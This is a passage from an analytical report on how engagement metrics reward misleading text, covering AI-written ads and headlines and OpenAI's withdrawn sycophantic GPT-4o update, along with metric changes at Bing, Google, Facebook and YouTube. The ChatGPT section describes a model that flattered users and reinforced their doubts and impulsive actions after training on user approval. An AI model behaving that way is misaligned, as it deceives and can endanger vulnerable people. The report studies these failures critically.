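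Baidu's engineers designed the training score to penalize factual errors and exaggerated or misleading claims, and they published the results of leaving those penalties out. The table shows each version after 150 steps of training. "Semantic quality" combines correctness, relevance to the search and avoidance of risky claims.

| What training rewarded | Predicted conversions per showing | Semantic quality |
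|---|---|---|
| Length and format only | 0.128% | 0.881 |
| Also conversions | 0.450% | 0.658 |
| Also variety | 0.320% | 0.621 |
| Also semantic quality | 0.184% | 0.935 |

Rewarding conversions more than tripled the predicted conversion rate but made the ads much worse by Baidu's own standard. Adding the semantic score brought the ads back up to that standard but gave up about 70% of the remaining predicted gain. The resulting ads were still predicted to do better than Baidu's original ads, but not nearly as well as those produced without the semantic score.

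The semantic score mixes several things, so the drop from 0.881 to 0.658 could reflect irrelevant ads as well as false ones. Software also predicted the conversions, and the unrestrained model may have been exploiting its mistakes. Even so, this is the most useful result from the live systems, because it estimates how many conversions are lost by restraining the model. The full system had a compliance rate of 94% in Baidu's automated screening, compared with 83% for the model it replaced.

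Rewarding conversions instead of clicks doesn't solve the problem by itself. It discourages ads that disappoint people as soon as they arrive on the site. But if someone buys the knee massager because an ad mentions herbal pads, the sale counts as a success even if the product doesn't include them.

### AI-assisted headlines in newsrooms

Newsrooms have started to test AI-written headlines against their own. Chartbeat's *What AI Headline Testing reveals about audience engagement* compares tests that customers ran on its software between January and June 2025. In tests that included AI-written headlines, the AI headlines won 27% of the time and the originals won 26%. Winning AI headlines raised click-through rates by an average of 55%, compared with 50% for winners in tests without AI.

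The company also counts "engaged clicks", meaning clicks from people who then actively read the page for a sustained time. Winning AI headlines raised these by 68%, while other winning headlines raised them by 54%. This is some evidence that AI headlines don't win only by luring people who leave at once. It doesn't show that the headlines were accurate, since someone can read a whole article looking for what the headline promised.

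Chartbeat sells the headline tool and added AI suggestions to it in 2024, so it has an interest in the result. It gives no sample sizes or margins of error, and its customers decided for themselves which headlines to mark as AI-written. More importantly, nobody randomly assigned newsrooms to use AI. Across all tests, those involving AI raised clicks by 32% and the others by only 6%, which Chartbeat takes to mean that AI helps even when its headlines lose. But newsrooms that try AI may also put more effort into testing. It is fairer to compare AI and original headlines within the same tests, where they performed almost equally.

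### Google's headlines for other people's articles

Google Discover is a feed of articles on Android phones and in Google's app. In October 2025, Google added short AI previews of "trending topics" to the feed (*New AI-powered features help you connect with web content*, 2025). By December, the technology news site The Verge had found AI-written headlines there, some of them false.

Google Discover showed an Ars Technica article under the AI-generated headline "Steam Machine price revealed", although the original headline warned readers not to expect a console's price for Valve's Steam Machine, a gaming computer (Engadget's *Google Discover is testing AI-generated headlines and they aren't good*). An article about a trick in the video game Baldur's Gate 3 became "BG3 players exploit children", according to Android Authority. Another AI headline said the US had reversed its ban on foreign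 drones but linked to a PCMag article that reported the opposite (CJR's *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026)).

In December 2025, Google called its AI-written headlines a small experiment. In January 2026, it told The Verge that they were now a feature that "performs well for user satisfaction", as 9to5Google reports. Google says each headline describes a topic that several outlets have covered and doesn't replace any one outlet's headline. But Android Authority's *Does this headline even matter?* (2026) points out that these items look much like ordinary articles, use an outlet's picture and link to its story. Readers see a notice that AI wrote the text only after they tap "See more".

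Google then tried AI headlines in its ordinary search results. The Verge had reported that an AI tool promoted as a way to "cheat on everything" was no help with cheating. Google cut the headline to "'Cheat on everything' AI tool". The Verge complained that the shortened version almost sounds like an endorsement (quoted in Gruber, 2026). Google said it wanted to match titles to people's searches and encourage "engagement with web content", according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Tested AI Headlines In Discover. Now It's Testing Them In Search*. Google had been rewriting titles in search results for years, but mostly by reusing text from the page.

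### Did clicks cause Google's errors?

Nobody has published evidence that Google trained its headline writer on clicks, and the errors look like summarizing mistakes. heise's *Clickbait directly from Google* notes that all of The Verge's first examples had exactly four words. Four words leave no room for the warning about the price in the Ars Technica headline. The software can also mix up facts when it combines reports from several outlets. Brevity alone doesn't easily explain the drone headline, which reversed the story's meaning.

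Some of the results resemble clickbait anyway, which The Decoder says conflicts with Google's own rules that Discover publishers should avoid it. The article under "Steam Machine price revealed" doesn't give the price, and a headline selected for clicks might mislead in the same way. Readers can't tell whether a misleading headline came from a summarizing mistake or from selection for clicks, but the two need different remedies. A better summarizing model would fix the mistake, while improving a model trained on clicks could make its headlines more misleading.

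Testing may still have helped the errors survive. Google kept the feature after journalists had published examples of its mistakes, citing its effect on "user satisfaction". If it measured satisfaction by feed use or quick ratings, someone who read that the price had been announced and scrolled on would have counted as satisfied. Each false headline was probably unplanned, and keeping the feature does not mean that anyone at Google decided to keep a particular one.

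Google has continued to add AI to Discover. *Google Discover now wants you to read and see less* (Sharma, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Google was testing a "Dive deeper" button that opens an AI overview instead of the publisher's article. Google's job listings in October described teams that would generate AI content for the feed (Southern, *Google Is Hiring To Generate AI Content For Discover*, 2026). In April, Google told CJR that it had no plans to roll out the headline feature in search results but would run similar experiments. Search Engine Journal notes that the Discover headlines went from experiment to feature in about a month.

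Google expects more caution from other websites. Its guidance now tells them to fact-check AI-generated content, including titles, by hand before publishing, according to Southern's *Google Tells Sites To Fact-Check AI Content Before Publishing* (2026).

### Who answers for text that a platform writes?

When a platform writes a headline or an ad, the public may blame the business whose name is on it. Publishers did not ask Google to rewrite their headlines, and Search Engine Journal found no setting for opting out of rewritten titles in search.

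Chen and colleagues describe no step at which an Alibaba seller approves the new title, although sellers may have agreed to automatic titles in some other way. Laws that judge a claim by its effect, like the EU's, might hold these sellers, too, responsible for titles they neither wrote nor read.

Courts have begun to consider how much responsibility the platform bears. A German court held Google liable for false claims in its AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, and Google is challenging the ruling (MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026)). Rhode Island's claim that Meta helps to create scam ads raises the same question about advertising, but Meta's advertisers select the suggested wording themselves, so Meta has an argument that Alibaba would lack.

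### When nobody reads the text first

Systems like Alibaba's can write, test and select text without anyone reading it. Checking each of the million titles in Alibaba's first test for one minute would take one person about eight years of full-time work. A company can instead estimate how often its titles are false by checking a random sample. A sample of 1,000 would take about two working days. If ten of those titles made claims that the product information didn't support, the true rate would probably be between 0.5% and 1.8%.

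Without such checks, false claims can build up in the training data. Suppose 1% of a model's titles invent a benefit, and these titles beat human-written ones 60% of the time, while honest titles win half the time. If the model learns to imitate its winning titles exactly, about 1.2% of its titles will invent a benefit in the next round, and about 6% will after ten rounds. Ten rounds of two-week tests take less than five months. Training can also exaggerate patterns in the winning titles, as it did with the word "shocking".

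Meta trained AdLlama on a single batch of human-written ads before testing it. Jiang and colleagues suggest feeding the results of AI-written ads back into training as a next step. They also suggest giving more weight to texts that advertisers are likely to select. This would add some human judgment to the score, but advertisers may prefer a flattering claim to an accurate one.

Full automation also makes people less likely to notice a deception. At Credit Karma and Amazon, employees who worked on the wording or dealt with customers eventually saw the problem. If software writes and selects the title for the knee massager, a customer who finds no herbal pads will probably complain to the seller. The seller can correct that one title, if the platform allows it, but the engineers who train the model may never hear about the complaint, and the sale will still count as a success in their data.

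## The ChatGPT update that users preferred and OpenAI withdrew

Before OpenAI launched a new version of ChatGPT in April 2025, some of the staff who read its answers thought something was wrong. The company released it anyway, largely because users in an A/B test had liked it. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic.

The update changed GPT-4o, the language model that ChatGPT used by default. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

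### From training to rollback

OpenAI improved GPT-4o partly through reinforcement learning, using reward signals that scored its answers on correctness, safety, whether users liked them, and other qualities. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including fresher data, adjustments to ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

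OpenAI produced many candidates for the update and gave some users the few that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. Users preferred the answers from one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily, four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to each new model, a step it called a "vibe check". A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said HH had felt off. It was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI's managers chose the good test results over these impressions.

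The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. The update also encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced users' anger and doubts, which could be dangerous for someone in distress. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

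### User approval in training and in the A/B test

User approval helped shape the update's answers during training. Approval in the A/B test couldn't change those answers, but it helped persuade OpenAI to release the update.

Training could have gone wrong even though each change looked harmless. For example, suppose someone describes a bad business idea. An honest answer gets 0.8 from the main reward signal and 0.4 from user ratings, while a flattering answer gets 0.5 and 0.9.

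| Weight of user ratings | Honest answer's score | Flattering answer's score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 30% | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.66 |

If two changes each add 10 percentage points to the weight of user ratings, the flattering answer outscores the honest one only when both changes are in place.

The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting this problem. It measured thumbs ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and how much people used ChatGPT. If the model had learned to earn thumbs-ups by flattering people, the flattery would also help it do well in the test. The test was therefore partly a check that the training had worked, so it could not independently show that the result was good.

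It is less clear why the test users liked HH when the public reaction was so hostile. One compliment can be pleasant, and people may need several conversations, or other people's screenshots, to notice that ChatGPT flatters everyone. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, fits this idea because it attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. But the people who complained may not have been typical, and OpenAI has not shown that most users came to dislike the update. The case for calling HH worse rests on its dishonest praise and the risks to users, not on how many people disliked it.

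### What OpenAI established and what it suspected

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward based on thumbs ratings | OpenAI states this as fact |
| Users in the A/B test seemed to like the update | OpenAI states this as fact |
| They were also more likely to return daily | Four employees told The New York Times |
| The combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy | OpenAI believes this but published no data |
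| User feedback amplified the shift | OpenAI calls this likely |
| ChatGPT's memory made sycophancy worse | OpenAI saw this in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect |

OpenAI could test its explanation by repeating the training without the thumbs signal and measuring how much sycophancy remained, but its account describes no such experiment. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the employees who examined HH concluded that they had given too much weight to conversations users liked. Laboratory experiments, such as those by Williams and colleagues, make that plausible, but they can't show how much each change contributed to HH's sycophancy.

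Before April, ChatGPT was already showing users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI was training GPT-4o on their choices, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. Early versions trained heavily on these choices hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two models. One person who worked on the model described the increase in ChatGPT's daily users as a "'wow' bump". Some employees had warned that training too much on users' choices could make the model unsafe.

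This may explain why the rollback did not solve the problem. The restored version, GG, dated from late March and was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the "last couple of" updates had this fault. OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in math, science and coding.

### Why the launch tests missed it

OpenAI's launch process did not specifically measure sycophancy. The offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, covered areas such as math, coding, personality and general usefulness. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, such as someone seeking help with a crime, and would not have flagged a chatbot for praising a user's bad business plan.

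OpenAI knew about the general risk. Its published guidelines for model behavior discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. For a simple test, a company could present the same weak essay as the user's own work and then as a stranger's, and see whether the model's opinion changes.

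Testers noticed the problem in the vibe check, but the check produced no score to compare with the A/B test results. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a comment on OpenAI's account, Willison (2025) argues that the company's biggest mistake was trusting the metrics over the testers. Bulan's objection to the "live tracking" notification failed in much the same way.

Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. Both accounts could be accurate if that discussion never became part of the formal review.

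### Did OpenAI keep its promises?

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to:

- add sycophancy tests to the launch process and improve its A/B tests
- let problems with a model's behavior block a launch, even if its metrics looked good
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch
- give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations

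OpenAI's promise to measure sycophancy has the strongest evidence of being kept. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which accompanied the model that replaced GPT-4o that August, reports that the sycophancy score on prepared conversations fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. The A/B tests in April had missed sycophancy, but OpenAI now measured it in a random sample of answers from early A/B tests of GPT-5. It was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

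These are large improvements, but OpenAI measured them itself and did not say how common sycophancy was before. It also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. By Goodhart's law, this makes the score less trustworthy, because a model can learn to avoid the flattery a grader recognizes and keep subtler kinds.

Outside evidence is thinner. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the group Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it could miss harmful patterns in long conversations. Detecting such problems is a different skill from avoiding flattery. Some users still complain that ChatGPT flatters everyone, but the five informal tests in TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* did not support this.

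OpenAI says it adjusted its training so that user feedback would not have too much influence. But in a December 2025 memo, Altman asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and said ChatGPT should be at the top of rankings like LM Arena. According to the article Low reposted, Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of using these signals and could now benefit from them. He might be right if the sycophancy tests can catch a recurrence.

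It is less clear whether a worried tester could now stop a launch. The best evidence would be a model that OpenAI held back because of its behavior despite good A/B results, but the newspaper investigations of late 2025 do not describe one.

The company also had a commercial reason to make ChatGPT more agreeable again. Many users found GPT-5 cold, and Altman soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October 2025, ChatGPT's head, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI scheduled GPT-4o's retirement for February 13, 2026, when 0.1% of users still used it every day, according to Fortune (2026).

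Some of the remaining users objected strongly. They had used GPT-4o for a long time and knew the alternatives, so their preference was more considered than a click on a thumbs-up button. We still can't tell from their objections whether the model was good for them, because users who were emotionally dependent on it could object in the same way.

### Harm to users

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so it cannot account for most of the harm people attribute to ChatGPT. For example, Adam Raine, a California teenager, began discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March 2025, before the HH update, and died by suicide in April. His parents sued OpenAI.

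Individual cases also can't show how often ChatGPT causes a crisis. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. But that estimate came from conversations after GPT-5's release, and some of these people would have been ill without ChatGPT. OpenAI maintains that it is still unsettled how much ChatGPT contributes, if at all.

Earlier evidence suggested that frequent use could be a bad sign. OpenAI and MIT researchers surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and had 981 people use it daily for a month. The people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Loneliness may have led to their heavier use rather than resulted from it. Either way, these users count as successes under a metric that rewards daily return.

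The researchers suggested encouraging people to take breaks during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and that the company did not adopt the idea until months later.

### Was the flattery planned?

The available evidence suggests that HH's flattery was unplanned at first. OpenAI's guidelines discouraged it, and no published document shows anyone asking for it. Whether the launch counts as "kept after notice" depends on what the people who approved it knew. If they had heard only that the model felt slightly off, they did not yet understand the problem, but if they had read the Slack discussion, they understood it and gave the metric more weight.

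GG is a clearer case of "kept after notice" because OpenAI left it in place after Altman had acknowledged the fault. The company adjusted the system prompt, but its GPT-5 system card says such changes have less effect than further training.

Several lawsuits allege that OpenAI planned the sycophancy. The Tech Justice Law Project (2025) alleges, in a complaint on behalf of Allan Brooks, a user who allegedly suffered delusions, that the company deliberately made ChatGPT "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic". Florida sued in June 2026 and called sycophancy a designed feature of GPT-4o, according to PPC Land. Eight more states sued on October 14, 2026, and presented sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement and dependency (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into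 ChatGPT and would keep improving them (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

The early warnings about user signals suggest that some employees foresaw a risk, but they do not show that anyone wanted ChatGPT to flatter people. The flattery would have been intentional if managers had known that it was driving the rise in daily users and had trained the model to produce more of it. The eight states may not need to prove intent, because their main claim is that OpenAI described harmful products as safe.

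Internal documents could show what managers knew. As part of an investigation by several states, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 for records on how it keeps users engaged and encourages them to return, according to Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*.

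## How companies noticed the problem and changed their metrics

OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days because users complained in public. Misleading headlines and labels seldom draw such complaints, partly because people outside the company never see the versions that lost the test. Some companies have still discovered that a metric was favoring the wrong variants, and published accounts and leaked documents show how they responded.

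### The bug that raised Bing's revenue by 30%

Microsoft's executives had two main long-term goals for Bing: a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) report in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* that a bug in an experiment gave some users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% because people had to search again, and revenue per user rose by more than 30% because the ads looked more relevant beside the bad results.

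By those measures, Microsoft should have kept the bug. The fault in the metrics was easy to spot because everyone knew the search results were worse. It is harder to spot when a misleading label raises bookings by 3%, because the change looks like an ordinary improvement.

To find a better metric, the team split the number of queries into three factors:

Queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

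Bing made sessions per user a key part of its criterion for judging tests, on the grounds that satisfied people come back more often. A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users couldn't be used instead, because the experimenters choose how many people see each version. Queries per session are ambiguous, since people who can't find what they want may keep searching or give up. Revenue still counted, with measures like sessions per user as a guardrail.

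Suppose people using the normal version average 10 sessions a month with 2 queries each, while people using a faulty version average 9.8 sessions with 2.25 queries each. The faulty version looks better on the old metric because total queries rise by about 10%, but it looks worse on the new one because sessions fall by 2%.

A drop of 2% is hard to detect. Kohavi and colleagues found that, for several of Bing's key metrics, running an experiment longer did not make the estimated effect more precise. They also had to assume that a better experience would eventually attract more users, because a controlled experiment can't measure that.

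Facebook got a similar result in February 2018, when a researcher turned off nearly all News Feed ranking for 0.05% of users. Engagement fell and people hid 50% more posts, according to Social Media Today. Facebook still made more money, according to Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021), so a team that looked only at revenue would have called the change a success.

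A blogger who worked at Amazon, glinden (2012), recalls that pop-up ads won A/B tests there and stayed up for months. Amazon took them down only after staff could show that the ads were hurting customer happiness and revenue in the long term.

### How Google measured what users learned

Google had a related problem with search ads. Showing more ads can raise revenue in a short test, but people who see too many poor ads may learn to ignore them, which Google's researchers call "ads blindness". *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains why running the test for longer doesn't reveal the blindness. The immediate effect of the extra ads varies with the season and with other changes to the site, and this variation can hide the smaller effect of people learning to ignore ads.

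Their solution has three steps:

1. Assign browsers at random to two groups and show both the same page, to check that they behave alike.
2. Show one group the existing page and the other the changed page, usually for about three months.
3. Show both groups the same page again. If one group now clicks less on ads, the earlier difference in treatment must have caused it.

This method gives no results until the three months are over, so the researchers added another group of browsers, chosen at random each day. These browsers see the changed page that day but have almost always seen the existing one before. By comparing them with the browsers that see the changed page every day, Google can track users' learning as it happens.

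Suppose a page with extra ads gets 6% more clicks at first. After three months, newcomers to the page click on 2.00% of its ads, while people used to it click on 1.84%, which is 8% less. Long-term clicks are then 1.06 × 0.92 = 0.975 times their original level, a loss of 2.5%. A short test would have measured most of the gain and little of the loss. Across ten changes, users' willingness to click approached a new level roughly exponentially, with the same learning rate each time. If half of such a shift took 60 days, a two-week test would capture only about 15% of it.

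*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that whether people became more or less likely to click on ads depended on the quality of the ads they had seen or clicked on, including the pages those ads led to. An ad that promises something its page doesn't deliver can get a click today and make the user less likely to click on anyone's ads later. The advertiser keeps the whole benefit of that click but bears little of the later loss, much of which falls on Google.

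Google changed its ad auction in 2011 to account for the long-term effect of showing an ad, giving more weight to users' satisfaction after a click. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say this was good for both users and the business, but give no revenue figure. They also built a model that predicts long-term effects from measurements available during a short test.

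The model does not cover changes to the interface, such as a smaller "Sponsored" label. The researchers found the effects of such changes much harder to understand. More generally, the method detects harm only if people learn from the harm. Someone who mistakes an ad for an ordinary result and never realizes it has no reason to become warier of ads.

### What Facebook's users did after a click

Facebook's feed ranked posts higher when they attracted many clicks, which gave clickbait an advantage. El-Arini and Tang reported in 2014 that a survey had exposed the problem. In 80% of cases, people preferred headlines that helped them decide before clicking whether to read an article. Facebook then began to consider how long people stayed away from Facebook after clicking a link, and how many people liked or commented on the post compared with how many clicked.

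Digiday pointed out that this could penalize publishers that deliver news quickly. A reader who wants a football score, finds it in five seconds and returns to Facebook looks just like one who has been tricked.

In 2016, Facebook said that the update had helped, without saying how much, but that publishers were still relying on clickbait. This time, staff sorted tens of thousands of headlines by whether they withheld essential information or exaggerated the story. Software then identified phrases typical of clickbait, much as a spam filter does, and Facebook demoted pages and websites that used them consistently. In 2017, Facebook extended this to individual posts and trained the software on hundreds of thousands of headlines.

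Judging the headlines themselves was an improvement, because Facebook no longer had to infer from users' behavior alone whether a headline misled people. But a filter that looks for certain phrases mainly detects a style of writing. One of Facebook's examples claimed that ginger tea was the secret to everlasting youth, and surrounded the claim with "WOW!" and "You've GOT to see this!" A publisher could remove both exclamations and keep the false claim.

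### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

YouTube found in 2011 that many people clicked on videos without really watching them. In a later account of its recommender, YouTube gave the example of a tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights. The fan clicks on a video whose title and thumbnail suggest match footage, but it shows someone in a bedroom talking about the match. The fan tries one video after another before finding the right one, and each failed attempt counts as a view.

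In March 2012, YouTube began choosing suggested videos by how much viewing time they would lead to, and it later extended the change to search. According to YouTube, views immediately fell by 20% and total viewing time immediately rose. The company kept the change despite the drop in views. Some creators then made their videos shorter so that more viewers would finish them, and others made them longer. YouTube warned that neither tactic was sure to work, because it counted a video's contribution to the whole viewing session, including whatever people watched next.

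Watch time makes it harder to profit from a false thumbnail, but it also counts time that viewers regret. According to Fortune (2019), critics inside and outside YouTube said that the metric rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. It can also reward a video that keeps promising a revelation and never delivers it. Such a video withholds information as clickbait does, but the effect is to keep people watching rather than to get them to click.

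YouTube responded by asking some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. Only videos rated four or five count towards what it calls "valued watchtime". Because few viewers answer, a model predicts how the rest would have rated each video, and YouTube checks the predictions against real answers it left out of the training data.

YouTube acknowledges that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, so for news and information it also relies on human evaluators. They judge, among other things, whether a video is inaccurate or deceptive and whether it delivers on its promise. Software trained on these judgments assesses the rest of the site's videos, and the results can override clicks, watch time and survey answers.

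YouTube began demoting "borderline" videos in 2019 and says this cut the time Americans spent watching them through recommendations from channels they did not subscribe to by 70%. That figure can include only the videos that YouTube's classifiers and evaluators recognized as borderline. When YouTube had earlier demoted tabloid-style videos, total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. Users apparently preferred a site with fewer of these videos, even though individual ones had done well enough to reach people's homepages.

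### Upworthy's attention minutes

In February 2014, Upworthy replaced pageviews and unique visitors with "attention minutes" as its main measure. It was frustrated with the available figures, including an implausible average visit of 21 minutes from Google Analytics. The company accepted that the change might lose it some traffic, according to Nieman Lab's *You won’t believe Upworthy’s new way of measuring audience engagement* (2014).

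Upworthy's *Implementing Attention Minutes, Part 1* (2014) defines a page as having someone's attention if its window is active and the person has recently clicked, scrolled or moved the mouse, or if a video is playing. In the sample code, "recently" means within five seconds. The metric therefore counts time when a video is playing but nobody is watching, and it soon stops counting time when someone reads a long paragraph without touching the mouse.

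A bigger weakness was that Upworthy published total attention minutes. Contently's *Why Brands Need to Pay Attention to Upworthy's Battle With Facebook* (2014) argued that minutes per visit would reveal much more. Suppose an overpromising headline brings in 100,000 people who stay for one minute each, and an honest one brings in 60,000 who stay for a minute and a half. The overpromising headline has the higher total, 100,000 minutes to 90,000, even though its readers were less interested in the article.

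Clickbait persisted at Upworthy after the site introduced the new metric. A new editorial director, Amy O'Leary, clamped down on it in March 2015, more than a year later. AdExchanger's *Upworthy's Original Content Pays Off* reports that the share of visitors who engaged with the content for at least 15 seconds rose from 71% in March to 80% in November. Monthly visitors fell from 16.7 million to about 13 million by early summer, then recovered to 20.9 million. Upworthy was also switching from repackaged material to original articles, so the gains can't be attributed to more honest headlines alone.

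### Five points for anger

Facebook's mistakes with emoji reactions are unusually well documented because a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked more than 1,300 internal documents. In 2017, the company was worried that people were posting and talking less, so it began counting each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes when ranking posts. Its reasoning was that choosing an emoji took more effort than tapping "like". Merrill and Oremus (2021) used the documents to trace what happened to that weighting in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*.

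| Date | Value of an angry reaction |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 likes |
| 2018 | 4 likes |
| 2020 | 1.5 likes |
| September 2020 | 0 |

Facebook staff saw the danger early. One asked whether the higher weight would fill the feed with more controversial posts, according to a screenshot that Nieman Lab (2021) describes. Another warned that it could inadvertently encourage spam and clickbait. Users could also misunderstand what the angry face did. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, encouraged people to use it to show dislike, although it made the software show them more posts of the same kind.

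In 2019, Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Several proposals to reduce the weight given to angry reactions in ranking failed that year. The fault was unplanned at first, but Facebook left it in place for roughly a year after the finding.

After Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity on the site did not change. The company adjusted other signals at the same time, so the new weight may not explain the whole improvement. Activity may have held steady because people used the angry reaction relatively rarely. In 2020, users clicked it 429 million times a week, compared with 11 billion "love" reactions and 63 billion likes. At four points each, angry reactions would have supplied less than 2% of the points from these three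 buttons.

The angry face was one part of a larger metric called "meaningful social interactions", which also favored comments and shares. Facebook built the first version in just over a month at the end of 2017, according to an internal note quoted by CNN. A spokeswoman told CNN that research supported the metric and that Facebook had tested several versions. But in memos reviewed by The Wall Street Journal (2021), data scientists reported "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. They found that misinformation was especially common among reshared posts, which the metric weighted heavily.

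Facebook could also demote posts that its software judged harmful, typically by halving their scores. An average post scored a few hundred points, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts scored as high as a billion. Even after being halved, a score that high was enough to put a post at the top of the feed. Capping the scores, or removing harmful posts from the ranking, would have avoided this problem.

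### "Bad for the world"

Facebook also asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world. Users were more likely to call a post bad if it had reached many people. A team trained software to predict which posts users would call bad and demoted those posts, as Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) describe in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*.

With the first version, people saw objectionable posts less often but also opened Facebook less often. An internal summary called the results good except for the drop in sessions, which had "motivated us to try a different approach". The team then demoted more posts, but less strongly. This left more objectionable content in the feed than the first version had, but neither sessions nor time on Facebook fell, and the company approved it.

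A Facebook spokesman said that the company never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent. The summary is consistent with that statement, because the weaker version still did some good, but it gives the drop in sessions as the reason for weakening a measure that worked. The survey has limits, because people may call a post bad for the world when it is accurate but upsetting, or when it criticizes their side.

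### What a guardrail can and cannot catch

Bing and Facebook both tracked how often people came back. A fall in sessions would have shown Bing's team that search results were getting worse, but at Facebook a fall in sessions counted against a change that reduced harmful content. This is probably because people can tell fairly soon whether a search engine has answered their question, and can switch to a competitor if it hasn't, while people who enjoy a false story have no such reason to leave. Return visits are therefore a good guardrail only where being misled makes people less likely to return.

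For the hotel site's "Free cancellation" label, refund disputes would be a better guardrail, but they are rare, so the site needs a large test to detect a change in them. By the rule of thumb for test sizes, it needs about 30,000 visitors per label to detect a rise in bookings from 5.0% to 5.5% of visitors, and about 128,000 per label to detect a rise in disputes from 0.20% to 0.25%. If the site stops at 30,000 and finds no significant increase in disputes, it has very little evidence that disputes didn't rise.

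A stricter rule would reject the label unless the data ruled out an unacceptable increase. This would slow testing and block some accurate labels, so a company might reserve the rule for prices, cancellation terms and other claims that can cost people money. The site would still have to wait until guests had tried to cancel. A quicker check is to ask a few hundred guests, just after they book, when they think free cancellation ends.

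### Keeping some users out of every test

Small harms can also build up over many launches. If 50 changes each reduced return visits by 0.1%, no single test would likely detect the harm, but together they would reduce return visits by about 5%. Large platforms can measure this with a holdout group, a random set of users who receive none of the changes. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis explains that holdouts are meant to measure the combined effect of many experiments over a longer period, and uses a nine-year Facebook holdout to study the effects of ads.

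Facebook has used the same idea to check its protections. Merrill and Oremus report that it turned off safety measures for some users, who then saw more misinformation and low-quality posts. This is good evidence that the measures worked, but collecting it made those users' feeds worse, so the test is harder to defend than one that withholds new sales tactics.

A holdout group can show that something has gone wrong, but not which of the 50 changes caused it. It also can't reveal a problem that the old version already had. If Amazon had kept a group of shoppers on its old Prime page, that group would have been signing up by accident too. A holdout that records only visits and revenue will miss deception that raises revenue, so the company also has to ask people what they believe. Facebook seems to have surveyed at least one such group. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, an index by Cameron,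 Wodinsky and colleagues, lists a document called "Surveying The 2018 Relevance Ranking Holdout".

### Reviewers, and people who can say no

The simplest way to keep misleading variants from winning is to remove them before the test. Reviewers who read a headline with its article at that stage don't yet know how many clicks it would bring, so they don't have to argue against a winning score, as OpenAI's testers did. YouTube's question about whether a video delivers on its promise would work equally well for headlines, ads and buttons. For systems that generate millions of variants, people could review a sample and train software on their judgments, as YouTube does.

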